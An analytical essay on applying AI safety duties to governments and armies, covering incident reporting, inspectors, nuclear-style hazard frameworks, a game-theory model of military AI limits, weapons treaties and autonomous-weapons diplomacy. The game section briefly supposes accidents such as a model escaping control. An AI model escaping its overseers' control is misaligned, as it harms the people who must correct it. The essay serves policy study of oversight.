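Federal agencies have workplace safety duties but generally can't be fined for breaching them. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 excludes government from its definition of an employer, though it requires federal agencies to run safety programmes. An executive order from 1980 makes most of them follow the same standards as companies, with exceptions for military personnel and uniquely military equipment. Inspectors can visit an agency and issue a notice, but not a fine. Congress made the Postal Service an exception in 1998. It has faced the same fines as private employers ever since and has kept delivering the mail, so fines seem compatible with running a public service. However, the Postal Service is funded mainly by postage, which makes it easier to fine than an agency funded by appropriations.

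Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 went further in cases of death by removing the Crown's immunity. A court can convict a government department if a gross breach of its duty of care caused a death and the way senior managers ran the department contributed substantially to that breach. The court can impose an unlimited fine, order the department to fix the fault, and make it publicise the conviction. But the Act has broad exceptions for public policy decisions, combat, dangerous military training, much counter-terrorism policing and parts of the emergency response. Most of the organisations convicted have been fairly small companies, and no government department appears to have been convicted.

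Three army reservists died in 2013 after a special forces test march in the Brecon Beacons on one of the hottest days of the year. The exception for hazardous training was an obstacle to a manslaughter charge against the Ministry of Defence, and Crown immunity prevented an ordinary safety prosecution. The safety regulator instead issued a *Crown censure*, a formal finding that it would have prosecuted if the law had allowed. The ministry accepted the finding. A censure carries no fine, but it puts the failure on public record, which a classified inquiry would not have done.

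Britain's data protection regulator, the information commissioner, can fine public bodies but is reluctant to do so. In 2022 the commissioner decided to rely mainly on reprimands for them, because a fine on a hospital takes money from patients. In 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland, where some people try to kill police officers, accidentally published the names of all its officers and staff. The commissioner fined it £750,000 and said the fine would have been £5.6 million without the policy. The Ministry of Defence paid a £350,000 fine for exposing the email addresses of Afghans who wanted to leave after the Taliban took over.

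A far worse leak from the same ministry in 2022 covered nearly 19,000 Afghan applicants. The government kept it secret under a court order until July 2025, and the commissioner imposed no fine. This suggests that a regulator is less willing to punish a breach when it learns of the breach in secret and no member of the public can complain. It doesn't show that fines fail to deter, because the ministry had not yet been fined for the earlier leak when this one happened.

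### An incident report that an agency cannot skip

Suppose Congress required every federal agency that runs a frontier model to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and an army unit found that its model had confused two men with similar names. The unit's commander would rather not report it. The older cases suggest how to write the law so that the incident is likely to be reported anyway.

The law has to state explicitly that the agency owes the duty. In both *Hancock* and *Ohio* the Court read general wording in the government's favour, and each time Congress had to add what it had left out. A statute that said agencies must meet "the same requirements" as companies would lead to the same lawsuits. The statute should instead list reporting, inspection and penalties separately. The law also cannot rely on the supplier to report. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters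 threats* (2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power, and would have AI providers notify a government agency of incidents promptly. Provider reporting works for a chatbot that the provider runs itself, but not for a model on the army's own network.

The report could go to a cleared inspector outside the Pentagon, much like the auditor Patel and Toomey propose. The inspector should also be able to read the system's logs directly, because someone who sees only what the army sends would never learn of an incident the army left out. The Safety Board's experience suggests that the statute should explicitly guarantee this access, to databases as well as documents, and should let members stay until their successors arrive. Congress restricted that practice for the Board in 2019 to get rid of members who could not work together, which made it harder to keep a quorum.

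Penalties are the hardest part. A fine large enough for the Pentagon to notice might take money from something more important. Better options would be to withhold money from the programme that ran the model, or to let the inspector suspend the system until the report arrived, as the NRC can with a reactor. If soldiers' lives depended on the system, a senior commander could override the suspension in writing. A named official could also certify every quarter that the unit had reported all its incidents. Knowingly making a false statement to the federal government is already a crime, so an official who knowingly signed a false certificate could be prosecuted without taking money from the unit's budget.

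All of these penalties should apply to the failure to report an incident, and other rules should deal with the incident itself, because an army that punished everyone who reported one would receive very few reports. American aviation works roughly this way. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it, and pilots send in tens of thousands of reports a year.

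Some systems may be too secret even for this. The president could exempt one for a year at a time, giving a signed reason to the intelligence or armed services committees. The Groom Lake case suggests that the exemption should cover publication but not the duty to tell the inspector. Each renewal could also state how many incidents the system had had, so that legislators would know about them when they approved it.

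Better drafting cannot fully solve the problem that the president appoints the inspector, commands the army and controls the prosecutors. States could fine federal sites for hazardous waste partly because governors don't work for the president. For classified AI, the only comparable outsiders are Congress and perhaps the courts. Wilson and Rachal's argument remains strongest for classified AI, which is a reason to expect less from AI duties on the military than from the same duties on a welfare office or a civilian laboratory.

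### A nuclear model for AI companies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, draws explicitly on nuclear practice. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would sort AI models into hazard levels, much as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to the models and the buildings. Military and intelligence AI for high-risk missions would undergo documented risk assessments and independent testing before use.

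The last of these would bind agencies to some extent, because an army that had to wait for independent tests could not deploy a model as soon as it liked. The other measures would apply to companies. The examiners would work at "companies developing the most advanced AI models", so a national laboratory that trained one would have no examiner, even though it might have helped to write the hazard scale. Defence contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents to the government, but the proposal does not mention any duty for the government to report what it discovers after delivery. A company that concealed a serious risk could face civil liability, but the proposal sets out no penalty for an agency that did the same.

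The proposal is to treat AI "the way America already treats nuclear materials", but America has treated those materials quite differently at private and government sites. The proposed examiners resemble the NRC's inspectors at private power plants, while the government's own models would be in a position closer to that of Hanford and Fernald before 1988. A short amendment could fix this by placing examiners wherever anyone trains a model above a given hazard level, whoever owns the building, and requiring military users to report incidents to them.

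Bills in Congress also raise the question of who the examiner works for. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. That may be a good place to regulate companies from, but to block a model trained by the Pentagon, the regulator would have to overrule a more powerful department that answers to the same president. The Energy Department's refusals to the Safety Board suggest that the Pentagon might refuse too.

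## Whether limits on one government weaken it against rivals

Even a regulator that could block a Pentagon model might hesitate to do so if the delay would help a rival army. The stakes are higher than in commercial competition because a country that falls behind could lose a war. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). They want responsible restrictions but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

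### A game between two countries

Suppose two equally strong countries, West and East, each choose whether to accept limits on their military AI. If only one refuses, it gains a lead worth 4 points a year, and its rival loses 4. A country without limits also has more accidents, such as a model escaping control, and each country loses 1 point a year as a result. The table gives West's yearly result first.

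| | East accepts limits | East stays free |
|---|---|---|
| West accepts limits | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| West stays free | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If East accepts limits, West gains 3 points a year by staying free and 0 by accepting limits too. If East stays free, West loses 2 points a year by staying free and 5 by accepting limits. West therefore prefers to stay free whatever East does, and East reasons the same way. Both end up losing 2 points a year, when they would have lost nothing by accepting limits together.

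West's choice depends on whether it gains more from the lead than it loses from accidents at home. If it lost 5 points to those accidents instead of 1, staying free would leave it with −1 rather than the 0 it would get by limiting itself when East is limited, and −6 rather than −5 when East is free. West should then limit itself even if East never does. The harm West's accidents do to East doesn't affect West's score, so a country might sensibly adopt rules against accidents at home but still need a treaty to protect its neighbours.

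How quickly West detects cheating matters if the game repeats every year and West promises to keep its limits only as long as East does. If East cheats and West finds out after a year, East gains 3 points in that year and then loses 2 every year, because both countries are now free of limits. By the end of the third year, East is worse off than if it had kept its promise. But if West takes ten years to notice, East gains 30 points first, and its losses take another 15 years to cancel that gain.

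A lead may also be brief. If the limited country can copy the free one's advances within two months, the free country is ahead for only a sixth of the year. That lead is worth about 0.7 points, less than the 1 point it loses to accidents, so the free country would do better to accept limits. This assumes that a lead is equally valuable in every month. If West could use the first month to cripple East's air defences, a brief lead might be worth as much as a long one.

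These numbers are only an illustration, and no government knows the real ones. A government that overestimates its lead or underestimates its risk of accidents will reject limits that would make it safer.

### What each duty costs an army

The game treats limits as a single choice, but safety duties would differ greatly in how much they hinder an army. Guarding model weights probably helps it, because a rival that steals them gets the model without paying to train it and erases the army's lead. But strict security slows researchers down and makes it harder to share a model with allies, so a laboratory in a hurry might neglect it unless the law requires it.

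Testing takes time, but it also shows whether soldiers can rely on a system. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen, after mistaking them for missiles. More realistic testing might have exposed the problem before the war. An army that is six months ahead of a rival can spend one month on testing and still have a five-month lead, with a better idea of what its system will do.

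Reporting incidents through a closed channel weakens an army very little, and a unit that learns from another unit's accident becomes stronger. Publishing the same reports could show an enemy how to fool the system, so an army has a good reason to resist publication, but not to withhold the reports from a cleared inspector.

Limits on use can put an army at a real military disadvantage. Suppose one army's drones need a human to approve each target and the other army's don't. If both sides jam each other's radio links, the first army's drones have to turn back while the second army's keep attacking. Testing and training can't fully make up for that.

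Other limits on use hardly affect the balance between rivals. A ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens gives a foreign army no obvious advantage. Limits on domestic surveillance might make it harder to find foreign spies, but they don't weaken tanks or aircraft. Many of the rules Forethought proposes against AI-enabled coups are of this kind, so the fear of falling behind is a weak argument against them. The exception is the rule against merging frontier development into a single project, which might advance faster.

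### How long a lead lasts

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines the argument that countries should put off safety rules until they have won the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". According to Abiri, the argument assumes that a lead lasts, that safety rules slow development substantially, and that winning brings more security than lightly regulated AI takes away. He is mainly concerned with rules for companies, but a government that exempts its own laboratories for the sake of speed makes the same assumptions.

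Most of the evidence on the first assumption comes from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. America had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted almost twelve times as much private investment in 2024. Abiri attributes the convergence to cheaper training, openly released models, researchers who change jobs, and Chinese engineers who found ways around limits on chip exports.

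Those figures are almost two years old. In December 2026 the strongest public models are still American, and the best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind. Catching up also gets much cheaper with time. Abiri reports that the cost of running a model fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If costs kept falling at close to that pace, a country that waited a year could run a model as good as last year's best for a small fraction of the price.

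Benchmarks may make the gap look smaller than it is. Abiri reports that the American lead on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, but by then the best models were approaching the maximum score, which left little room for a gap. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models. None of these figures measures how well an army can use a model.

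People who favour racing can reply that a lead of a few months may be enough. A model that finds software flaws could break into a rival's networks before the rival has a similar model to find and repair the flaws. A small lead might also grow if AI speeds up AI research. Abiri concedes that even one year of superiority could justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits, but argues that rivals usually obtain the same dangerous capabilities soon afterwards, while the risks of weak oversight remain.

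The reply is strongest for hacking, because an agency can use a model for hacking almost as soon as training ends. It is weaker for most other military work. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil three years after the public release of ChatGPT, so a month of testing would have added little to the delay. An army that takes years to buy and install software can't easily exploit a six-month lead, whether or not it has safety duties. For hacking tools, a law could require testing during training, so that most of the tests were done before the model was finished.

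### Treaties that start with the state

Most AI safety law binds companies but not armies. The EU AI Act, for example, excludes defence. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons bind governments first. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, each member country promises never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, and must prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for states and requires them to extend the ban to private persons through criminal law.

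This order made sense because governments had built almost all of these weapons. But it left a gap for private persons, whereas AI law leaves one for governments. The United States joined the biological convention in 1975 but did not pass a criminal law to carry it out until 1990. A Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, showed the danger from private groups in 1995, when it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

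The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and was one of the three governments that kept its official texts, yet it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, many of them at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992, after a defector described the programme to British intelligence.

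The Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons for nearly two decades while the United States kept to it, yet it is hard to find anything the United States lost as a result. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because the country had nuclear weapons and its generals saw little use for biological ones. The best-documented victims of the Soviet programme were Soviet citizens. This is some evidence that a country can safely limit itself alone, but only when it gives up a weapon it doesn't need. Military AI is much more useful than anthrax, and the Soviet weapons could have done terrible harm in a war.

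The chemical convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which visits military sites and ordinary chemical plants. By 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. A procedure called managed access lets a country cover sensitive equipment or switch off computers while inspectors look around. This is a useful precedent for allowing outside inspection while protecting secrets.

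Inspection did not stop every breach. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the inspectorate later concluded that the Syrian air force had gone on to use sarin and chlorine. Members can demand a surprise inspection of a suspected site, but none appears to have done so. An American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Even so, a programme is harder to hide under a treaty whose inspectors visit than under one with no inspectors.

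AI has something in common with both kinds of weapon. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre with buildings and a power supply that are visible from space, so inspectors might find an undeclared site much as they would find a chemical plant. But a trained model is as easy to hide and copy as a vial of anthrax. A software update could also remove a drone's need for human approval the day after an inspector had examined it and seen nothing wrong. A treaty on training would therefore be easier to check than one on use, although armies most fear being the only ones to accept limits on use.

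Governments may accept a limit that a rival rejects, then abandon it once they think they might need the weapon. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave up anti-personnel landmines for years under the treaty banning them, which Russia never joined. In 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, all five began to withdraw from the treaty.

### Military AI in Geneva and A Coruña

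Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028, but left open whether it will be legally binding. The conference's president told reporters that the mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument because some countries objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

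The United States wanted guidelines and proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Around 100 countries supported binding rules (Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026), but Israel joined the United States and Russia in opposing them. Since the convention works by consensus, any member can block a decision.

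The claim that existing law is enough is hard to reconcile with a fear of falling behind. If the laws of war already forbade everything a new treaty would forbid, joining it would put a law-abiding army at very little disadvantage. Opponents presumably expect a treaty to restrict something that is now legal, or worry that an adversary would sign and cheat. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers existing law insufficient and regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules (ICRC 2026).

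The convention covers armed conflict, so even a binding protocol to it would not normally govern a leader who used autonomous weapons against peaceful protesters at home. The protocol would also not regulate how a defence laboratory tests a general-purpose model or guards its weights.

Summits on military AI have covered more of these subjects, but their agreements have no legal force. The latest summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced a document with 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, risk assessments, and robust testing and training for operators. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed at first, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45.

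Neither the United States nor China signed the 2026 REAIM summit document. According to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from the Singapore research institute RSIS, both had endorsed the first summit's document in 2023, and the United States had endorsed the second in 2024. The 2026 document omitted an expert commission's recommendation of a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. RSIS attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states' reluctance to accept any conditions on their arsenals.

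Ukraine did sign, while fighting a war in which both sides use drones heavily. A government at war has more reason than most to avoid rules that would weaken its army. Ukraine's signature therefore suggests that it doesn't regard testing and human responsibility as a serious handicap, although the commitments aren't enforceable.

The two largest military powers have meanwhile talked directly. In September, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to create a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans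 in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer examines each target, or that an officer approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute. Until they define the word, neither country could accuse the other of breaking the promise, so the agreement does little to change either country's incentives.

### Measuring the cost of limits

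A defence ministry could fairly easily measure how much testing and reporting duties slow it down by recording how many days each duty added before a system reached the troops, how many faults the tests caught, and how long purchasing and installation took. The argument that such duties weaken a government against its rivals would fail for duties that added two weeks to an 18-month purchase, but it would be strong for duties that regularly delayed urgent software repairs during a war.

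Limits on use need a different test. An army could run the same exercise many times under heavy jamming, with drones that need human approval to attack and with drones that don't, and record how often each kind wins and how often it attacks its own side. A large advantage for the unrestricted drones would support waiting for a treaty before giving them up, while a small one would suggest that a country could accept the limit alone. The results would probably be secret, but legislators with clearance could read them before voting on a ban.

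Detection is the hardest part to test because there must be a violation to detect. A government could hide a large training run in one of its own data centres and ask a separate team to find it with only the access a foreign inspector would have. A second team could try to identify which of the government's drones carried software that attacks without approval. If the first team usually succeeded within months and the second usually failed, diplomats would do better to negotiate limits on training before limits on weapons.
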